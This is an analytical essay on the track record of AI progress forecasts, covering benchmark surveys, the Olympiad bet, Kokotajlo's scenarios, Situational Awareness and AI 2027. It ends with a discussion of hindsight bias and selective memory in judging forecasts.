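The MATH result came out in the first month of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants had until the end of October to take it into account, yet both groups gave low probabilities to the MATH score that followed. Forecasting is easier over shorter periods, and Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025, made only a year ahead, was close on most benchmarks.

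### When forecasters expected too much

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little, because the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They may also have been slightly too high for economic measures, such as technology companies' market value.

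When Metaculus's forecasts in this tournament were too high, they were usually far too high. Results below the median forecast fell below the 10th percentile more often than they fell between the 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Some of these errors are weak evidence of how well anyone understood AI. The price of graphics cards rose because the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners were buying them. A question about the world's fastest supercomputers mostly concerned machines built for scientific simulations. Prieto was about 80% confident that the forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and thought the evidence of overestimation elsewhere was weaker. A 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions had found weak signs that forecasters expected faster AI progress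 than occurred. So before ChatGPT, it was not clear from the record that a careful forecaster should start to expect faster progress.

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score:

$$S = \log_2\frac{p(x)}{u(x)}$$

Here x is the result, p(x) is the probability density the forecast gave it, and u(x) is the density it would have had if the forecast were spread evenly over the whole range. A higher score is better, and zero means no better than the even spread. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, so it typically put about 1.6 times as much probability near the result as the even spread would have. It averaged 2.17 on numerical questions of all kinds, or 4.5 times as much.

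Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, thought this comparison was unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known. He also objected to reading too much into the finding that only about 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

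A smaller set of Metaculus questions comes closest to scoring the AI risk community itself. In late 2019 and early 2020, a group of AI safety experts and top Metaculus forecasters answered questions about AI on a separate part of the site. On the 11 numerical questions with known answers, they averaged 1.77, much better than the later tournament's 0.70, and they showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. This is mildly encouraging for the community, but the questions differed from the tournament's, there were very few of them, and the safety experts were forecasting alongside some of the site's best users, who may deserve most of the credit.

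### Olympiad gold

Members of the AI risk community also disagreed with one another about the pace of progress. In November 2021, while arguing about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they gave different odds on an AI winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of their bet the following February.

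Christiano had started at 4%. He doubled his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because an AI would have four attempts and might get an easy set of problems in one of them. He still gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

They bet credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. If the AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would have been only slightly closer to the truth:

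$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

One bit means that a reader who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If Yudkowsky had lost, the reader should have given Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. Christiano soon qualified this, saying that readers could reasonably hardly change their minds because neither man had studied the question carefully.

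AI reached gold standard in July 2025. Whether Yudkowsky won on the exact terms is debatable. He had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which was clearly met. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest and adopted the time limits and other conditions of an existing challenge, according to his clarification quoted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky deserves the credit in substance because his probability was better.

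It was still a low probability, and one success can't show that it was well judged. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave the Olympiad result 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. So on this question, one of the community's most prominent members gave the correct outcome about twice the probability that the specialists did, while Christiano, another prominent member, did no better than the specialists.

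Christiano suspected that the people building AI were more bullish than either of them. He believed most people who worked in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, although he guessed that most AI academics would have taken his side. Users of Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, were also much more bullish. Soon after the post appeared, one of them bet the probability down from 58% to 40% and thought that was a good deal. Such markets are unreliable on questions that take years to resolve, because few people want to tie up their funds to correct the odds. Even so, underestimating AI progress was less common than the tournament suggests.

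The bet also settled little of the argument that had led to it, which was about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Christiano had said that a gold medal would make him think powerful AI was likely to come sooner, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But a gold medal could come early without a sudden leap in ability. In 2024, the year before the gold, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard, one point short of gold. Christiano had thought silver or bronze considerably more likely than gold, and a silver followed by a gold fits his picture of gradual progress at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's picture of sudden leaps. The two also looked for a prediction on which Yudkowsky would take the bolder position, but they found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days".

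## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 from people worried about AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a disagreement that would resolve soon. The AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, invited forecasts on eleven questions that would all resolve within about a year. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

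Most respondents were worried about AI. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey did. But only about 15% had more than five years' experience in AI, so the survey mostly tests people who started working on it after the AI risk community made its early claims.

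Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
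| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a program is given scores 0 and a strong expert's solution scores 1, so scores above 1 are possible. Two rows have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

These forecasts were good. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a prediction of no change, even if o3's scores are used as the starting point. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, though. Its median was almost exactly right because most people who answered before o3 guessed too low and most who answered afterwards guessed a little too high.

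The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Forecasts for OSWorld are hard to judge because its makers changed most of the tasks halfway through the year.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The other six questions were about AI's effects and dangers, including four on whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its own models in a given area.

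| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
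| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The three risk forecasts that resolved have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to mean much. In the largest error, this unusually worried group underestimated how soon AI would give beginners meaningful help with dangerous weapons, at least by OpenAI's own standard.

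The forecasters also expected much less revenue than the companies earned. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over all seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the expected 80%, so the group's confidence was about right overall.

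### Who did best

Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford fourteenth. In a random ordering, both would finish in the top 14 about one time in a thousand. Both already had reputations for judging AI well, so this is decent evidence of skill. Cotra had also answered a week before o3, so she lacked information that many of her competitors had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard. Two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he founded, came 10th and 16th, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Staff could keep their names off the results, so the group may have done worse overall than these placings suggest.

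People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, and Ege Erdil, who cofounded the AI company Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI in the early 2030s, while Erdil thought it was decades away, largely because he considers benchmark scores a poor guide to progress towards it. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

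### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her 2025 answers and made forecasts for 2026. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted $17 billion in revenue.

She soon began underestimating progress instead. When she made her forecast for 2026, the best model could finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she chose 24 because progress might have sped up. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

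Her other numbers also look low. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80%, but the best model had reached 94% by September. She predicted a combined revenue rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

She also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If those odds were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. She reviewed them on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

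| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film: not done |
| Making games | Write a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Write an excellent text game: not done |
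| Mathematics | Solve the Olympiad's hardest problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

The last entry was doubtful because AI had found important proofs but explained them badly. Cotra was thinking mainly of the mathematics, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the following month left little doubt about that part.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The table weakly supports her conclusion, since AI had completed about four tasks by mid-August, compared with the three it would have completed at a steady pace towards five.

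Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully take over AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of a permanent loss of control over some AI systems. Neither has happened, with less than a month to go. These low probabilities show that not everyone worried about AI predicts imminent doom. The results of the AI Digest's survey for 2026 won't be available until the year is over.

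### A history of the future, written in 2021

Kokotajlo made a more ambitious forecast in August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described AI's next five years. He wrote what seemed most plausible for each year, then treated it as fact when he wrote the next.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him. The main claims they discussed came out as follows:

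| Claim | Date in the essay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue soon repays the cost of training models | 2023 | Right |
| America restricts chip sales to China | 2024 | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda becomes a major force | 2024–2026 | Apparently wrong |
| Developers make models work longer on each answer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Mostly right |
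| Agents emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Right about agents, wrong about the method |
| Useful AI assistants arrive | 2026 | Right |
| Political factions build separate internets | 2026 | Wrong |
| AI has no visible effect on economic growth | 2026 | Roughly right |

Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo, went further in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," but he also listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong.

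A more systematic review, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. If partly right claims count as half, the score falls from 83% for 2022 to 70% for 2023 and 56% for 2024. The reviewer spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after hearing from Lifland. Some claims were easy to get right, such as that hype would build in 2022.

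Others were impressively specific. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok-2, from that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. More important, he described models writing notes to themselves as they worked towards an answer and groups of models checking one another's work, both of which are now standard.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed. A model that predicts text can become one that writes it, then one that uses writing to reach better answers, and then an agent. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His forecast showed real foresight about the path AI would take, and it was much more specific than anything Yudkowsky or Hanson wrote in 2008. But by August 2021 he already had GPT-3, the scaling laws and Cotra's estimates of future training runs to work from.

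Some of his mistakes came from expecting too little. He thought growth in chatbot users would slow in 2024 and imagined hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, but there are now more than a billion. He also expected no self-driving cars, though robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. The reviewer thought he had generally done better on technical claims than on AI's effects on society.

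### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, shows the same weakness more clearly. Several people have graded it, and the main results are in *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, March 2026) and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (June 2026). Claude did much of the analysis for both.

| Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outdoes college graduates at much mental work by 2025 or 2026 | Broadly right |
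| Compute and algorithms each improve about 3.2-fold a year | Roughly right |
| $520 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Too low |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 | Right for OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
| Openly released models fall far behind | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| America starts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |

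The investment forecast is his most celebrated success. Matthews says 2026 spending is on course to reach $650–700 billion, at least 25% above the forecast, which many readers had found outlandish. Some of that spending is probably unrelated to AI, so the real gap may be smaller.

Aschenbrenner lost marks for his revenue forecast in both scorecards, which appeared before July, because the best figure Harris found in March was $60 billion. If his forecast required a single company to earn $100 billion, it was still too high.

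Aschenbrenner's forecast about compute and algorithms mostly extended an existing trend. He expected each to improve 3.2-fold a year, which together makes about tenfold, and effective compute had already been growing at nearly that rate since 2020. He deserves credit for believing that the trend would continue even though this required enormous sums of money.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that companies would next improve AI by giving models more computing power while they answered. OpenAI released its first such model three months later. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so inside knowledge may have helped him.

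His political forecasts did much worse. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (May 2026) counted eight technical and infrastructure predictions that had come true and eight others that had failed. The failures included predictions of a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Dubach chose which claims to count, so the equal number of hits and misses is weak evidence of Aschenbrenner's overall accuracy, but the split between technology and politics is striking.

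His mistake about open models matters for the same reason. Aschenbrenner wanted America to keep its companies' methods and models secret so that China could not catch up. Chinese developers now release models that are only three to six months behind the best American ones. One reader objected that this gap is still large enough to drive an arms race. Even so, secrecy would give America a lead of a few months, far less than the lasting advantage Aschenbrenner wanted.

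### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Some of the authors expected this to happen later than 2027. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number, it compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for instance, took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, roughly a third of the predicted pace, since the scenario had allowed about two months. Overall, the group estimated that progress had moved at 65% of the scenario's pace.

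If progress continued at a constant fraction v of the scenario's pace, an event they had dated X would happen at

$$T = 2025.25 + \frac{X - 2025.25}{v}$$

With v at 0.65, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of from the start to the end of 2027.

Some of the predictions behind the 65% figure were much more accurate than others. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the top SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. The length of software tasks AI could finish was growing at 66% of the pace in their published model, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in another version. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure to 75%.

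In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. The authors had by then removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so the rise doesn't measure acceleration alone. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. That speedup matters more than most of the other measures because the scenario's takeoff depends on it.

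Later evidence is more favorable to them on that point. They expected AI to make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work implies a factor of about 1.8, although METR may not have measured exactly the same thing. They also expected the leading company to earn $55 billion a year in 2026. The July figures imply that either OpenAI or Anthropic was earning at least $50 billion a year.

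But the scenario gets harder to match as it goes on, because its curves steepen. It implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people three weeks, or about 120 working hours, with 80% reliability. In May 2026 METR measured 3.1 hours. To reach 120 hours by December, the task length would have to double every six or seven weeks. Being on pace in 2025, when the curve was still fairly flat, was therefore much weaker evidence for the scenario than it sounded.

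The political forecasts were again less accurate than the technological ones. In the scenario, China's government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring compute a priority. The authors had seen no sign of this by August. They had also expected one American company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but in February they put the lead at no more than two months. Their least accurate numerical forecast was for public concern about AI, which they had expected to rise much faster in polls than it did.

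These errors matter to the argument about danger because in both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a race between America and China pushes people to take risks with AI that they might otherwise avoid. The writers have forecast AI's abilities much better than governments' responses to it.

### Fifty-three predictions

An independent writer in Hamburg has followed the scenario more closely than anyone. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on LessWrong that April, sorts 53 of its predictions by how they stood at the time:

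| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Too early to test | 9 |

The writer adds up the top three rows and reports that 51% of the predictions were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were emerging or too early to test would raise this to 87%. Only 14 predictions had come true, so neither number is a success rate. The tracker also has no category for failed predictions, so the lowest rating a prediction can get is that it is running late.

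Its author mainly concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The best example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. But finding security flaws is itself a capability, so it would be more accurate to say that AI learned to hack sooner than in the scenario, while some of its other abilities came later. The Cybench forecasts also underestimated AI's hacking ability.

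The authors have repeatedly changed their dates. FutureSearch (2026), a company that helped with the original forecasts, reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers had moved to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April Kokotajlo moved his median back to mid-2028, though this forecast was for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster measured progress as one reason. Another was a new judgement about what the measurements meant. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long a task such an AI must handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

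Revising a forecast is sensible, and publishing every revision is better practice than most forecasters follow. But because the forecast changed, anyone who credits the authors with a date should say which version it came from.

### Compared with whom?

Matthews writes that Cotra and Wildeford were "a lot closer to right than the rest of us". He may be correct, but the people he compares them with didn't take the survey. Nobody gave its questions to a matched group of AI researchers who were not worried about AI, and mainstream experts wrote no comparable scenarios.

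The nearest thing to a comparison is between two forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete in 2026. Cotra's January forecast implied that this length would double about every five months. The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter measure in April and May, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50%. The median expert's forecast on that measure started from 1.5 hours and implied a doubling about every seven months. Both forecasts were too slow, but Cotra's was closer, even though she had three months' less information. However, this compares one unusually good forecaster with the median of a large, mixed group, and the two forecasts used different measures.

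The results show that several prominent people worried about AI understand current AI well, which counts strongly against the idea that such people are fantasists who ignore evidence. Without a comparison group, however, the results cannot show that worry, or membership of the AI risk community, made anyone more accurate.

These forecasts are also weak evidence for the older claim that the community foresaw deep learning. In late 2024 a forecaster knew which method was working, which companies were using it, how much they planned to spend and what their models had scored the month before. In 2010 none of this was settled, and even in 2015 there was no transformer and no published scaling law for language models. Small mistakes also grow less over a single year. Misjudging an annual growth rate by a factor of 1.3 produces an error of 30% after one year and a factor of nearly 14 after ten.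 Cotra placed third on one-year questions but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress in her 2020 report.

Kokotajlo told Collier that the number of technological changes a forecaster has to foresee is a better measure of difficulty than the number of years. In "What 2026 Looks Like", he had to foresee models going from predicting text to writing it, then to reasoning, and then to acting as agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but includes more changes, among them AIs that keep learning after release, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. By this measure, the part of the scenario that frightens people is harder to forecast than anything he has got right so far.

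## How memory and selection change the record

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, so anyone can check what he wrote. Many other claims to have foreseen AI's progress depend on what people remember thinking, or on which old forecasts someone chose to quote. Memory and selection can both make a group's forecasts look better than they were, even when everyone is honest.

### The Gurkha experiments

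Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same, but their account ended with a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the real one. Each of these four groups got a different ending, so three of the endings were false.

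| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with other students and other cases, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

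Learning a result can be a good reason to revise a probability, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. But in the second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't. In the third, he asked people who knew it to guess how other students who didn't know it had answered. In both experiments, the people who knew the outcome gave estimates that were about nine points too high.

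The third experiment matters most for judging mainstream experts. People who know that deep learning succeeded will tend to think researchers in 2012 should have seen it coming. They will also misjudge which clues stood out. Students read in the Gurkha account that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Baidu's 2017 scaling curves likewise look far more important to someone who knows about GPT-3.

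On average, naming an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, so a 10% chance would become about 18%. A distortion of this size could make a vague suspicion look like a reasonable forecast, but it wouldn't make someone who had dismissed neural networks seem to have expected them to win.

Memory may distort more. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as whether he would meet Mao. The students didn't know that they would later have to recall their answers. After two weeks, 67% of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months the figure was 84%, though the difference between the two is only on the edge of statistical significance. For those events, the typical remembered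 probability m was related to the original probability p, both in percent, by

$$m = 54 + 0.37\,p$$

Someone who had given an event 20% would therefore typically remember giving it about 61%. Part of this error is ordinary forgetting. Most events that happened had seemed fairly likely beforehand, so a student who had forgotten an unusually low estimate and guessed would usually guess too high. But the students had only six months to forget, while people who describe what they expected from AI in 2012 have had many years.

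Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants, and failures from 2024 and 2025. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Registering their predictions in advance made no difference to how expected their results seemed to them afterwards. Hartmut Blank and his colleagues, who ran the study, had assumed it would, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. So someone who remembers foreseeing deep learning isn't necessarily mistaken.

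The AI risk community knows about hindsight bias, and LessWrong's reference page *Hindsight bias* describes the Gurkha experiment. But knowing about the bias seems to help very little. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) reports that people who knew about it and tried to correct for it still couldn't. The Center expects the bias to be worse among professionals whose careers and self-esteem depend on seeming accurate, which could describe AI researchers as well as people who warn about AI.

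The center suggests asking whether you would have been surprised if the opposite had happened, which might help. It's a good way to tell a forecast from a general readiness to believe that AI might be important. If deep learning had stalled in 2013, Yudkowsky would hardly have been surprised, because he had guessed two years earlier that AGI needed about ten more deep insights, but Legg would have been, because he expected a learned "proto-AGI" by 2019.

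Misremembering the past also affects forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who remember always being right will trust their next prediction too much.

### Did AlphaGo surprise MIRI?

LessWrong users have disagreed about how people at MIRI reacted to AlphaGo in 2016. One, who had been following neural network research closely, recalled that everyone around MIRI seemed surprised to see such a program in the 2010s instead of the 2020s or 2030s. Another, who was in MIRI's office the week AlphaGo came out, remembered no such shock. This user said the mood was more like "yep, here's a bit of What Was Foretold", although nobody had predicted that exact event. When asked what the memory of surprise was based on, the first user no longer remembered.

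Documents from the time settle most of this. In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. On 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was at least ten years ahead of the trend. He called it a real sign that little time might remain, unlike Kasparov's defeat at chess. That September he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind", and in the essay MIRI published in 2017 he said he wouldn't have predicted it.

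So the timing did surprise them, and somebody writing as an insider at MIRI later agreed that it had been an important update. The memory of a calm office may still be accurate, because Yudkowsky had long argued that a new algorithm could bring a sudden jump in ability, and AlphaGo was a sudden jump. But people who expect sudden jumps can feel vindicated by almost any surprise, including one they would have bet against, and a few years later they can easily forget that it surprised them.

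Yudkowsky could fairly count AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. If he would have given such fast progress a 10% chance and Hanson 2% (both numbers are invented), the result would favour Yudkowsky's view five to one, even though he wouldn't have expected it either.

Like MIRI, most people who followed computer Go were surprised, and the exceptions were mainly the people building the programs. Yudkowsky has credited DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with a bold and correct prediction about Go.

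### GPT-3 becomes obvious

Mainstream researchers' memories change too. Branwen described this happening with GPT-3 two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He recalls that when the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, the consensus was that it was disappointing, a colossal waste of computing power for modest gains. Half a year later, he writes, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along", and by 2022 they were complaining that it was boringly obvious that larger models would do better.

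Branwen names nobody, so we can't tell how many researchers did this or whether some of them really had predicted it. He was also a committed supporter of scaling with a low opinion of its critics. But the surveys also support his account. The published date for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, which one would not expect if the field had foreseen GPT-3. The disappointment also extended beyond mainstream researchers. Nostalgebraist, who later criticised Cotra's report, wrote a LessWrong post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper".

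Diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, are a useful contrast. They rose from obscurity in 2020 to dominate image generation. As of 2022, Branwen hadn't seen anyone even try to explain why people should have expected that, perhaps because nobody's reputation depended on it.

Branwen's own essay also shows how easy it is to match a vague forecast to a later event. For 2023 and 2024, he predicted that there would probably be at least one big shift that nobody expected. In a later note, he suggested that this was the excitement over ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's effect on the big technology companies was also his worst miss, so the same event appears as both a hit and a miss. Branwen left both notes beside the original text, where readers can see the problem, but someone relying on memory might recall only the hit.

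### Forecasts that nobody published

Some people say they foresaw deep learning but kept quiet. The LessWrong user who remembered MIRI's surprise claimed to have predicted almost every major transition in the field since about 2015, mostly by reading the summaries of many papers. The user had deliberately kept these predictions off the record, but named people who might remember some from 2016 and 2017, and admitted to stating one more clearly in hindsight than at the time. One forecast, that AlphaGo would win some games against Lee Sedol but lose the match, led to a bet and was wrong.

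In a stronger example, Yudkowsky wrote in his Facebook post that he had already told people privately that a sharp jump in a neural network's performance at Go would be a warning sign. Outsiders can't check this, but it deserves more credit than a claim made years later because he wrote it on the day of the announcement, when anyone from those conversations could easily have contradicted him.

People can have good reasons to keep forecasts secret, such as the fear of encouraging others to build a dangerous AI. But those whose secret forecasts were wrong have little reason to reveal them later, so the ones that eventually come out will look more accurate than the full set.

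A forecaster can keep a prediction secret and still prove later that they made it, by publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the text can recompute the string, but working out the text from the string is impractical. The forecaster adds random characters to the prediction, so that others can't find it by testing likely sentences, and publishes the resulting string. After the event, the forecaster reveals the full text and anyone can check that it produces the same string. Readers still need to see the text behind every string the forecaster published, because a forecaster could publish strings for ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

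LessWrong users have argued about whether the lack of such proof should count against a person. If a verified prediction would raise your opinion of someone, then its absence should usually lower it. The effect may be small, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain writer foresaw deep learning, and that one in four people who foresaw it would have left proof. If this writer left none, the chance becomes

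$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

An unpublished forecast is therefore no disgrace, but it can't add anything to a track record either.

### A hundred random dates

Even a written forecast can mislead if people remember it only because it came true. Suppose that 100 people each pick a year at random from the next fifty, and that AGI then arrives somewhere in the middle of that period. The year itself and the two on either side make up five of the fifty, so the expected number of people who land within two years of the truth is

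$$100 \times \frac{5}{50} = 10$$

Suppose a hundred people guess the year of a breakthrough, and ten of them land within two years of it by chance. About two of the ten will probably have named the exact year. Journalists will interview only these ten, not the other ninety, and ask how they knew. All ten will have reasons, and some will sound good.

A second success is better evidence but still not conclusive. If the ten each pick a random date for another event, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will again be within two years of it.

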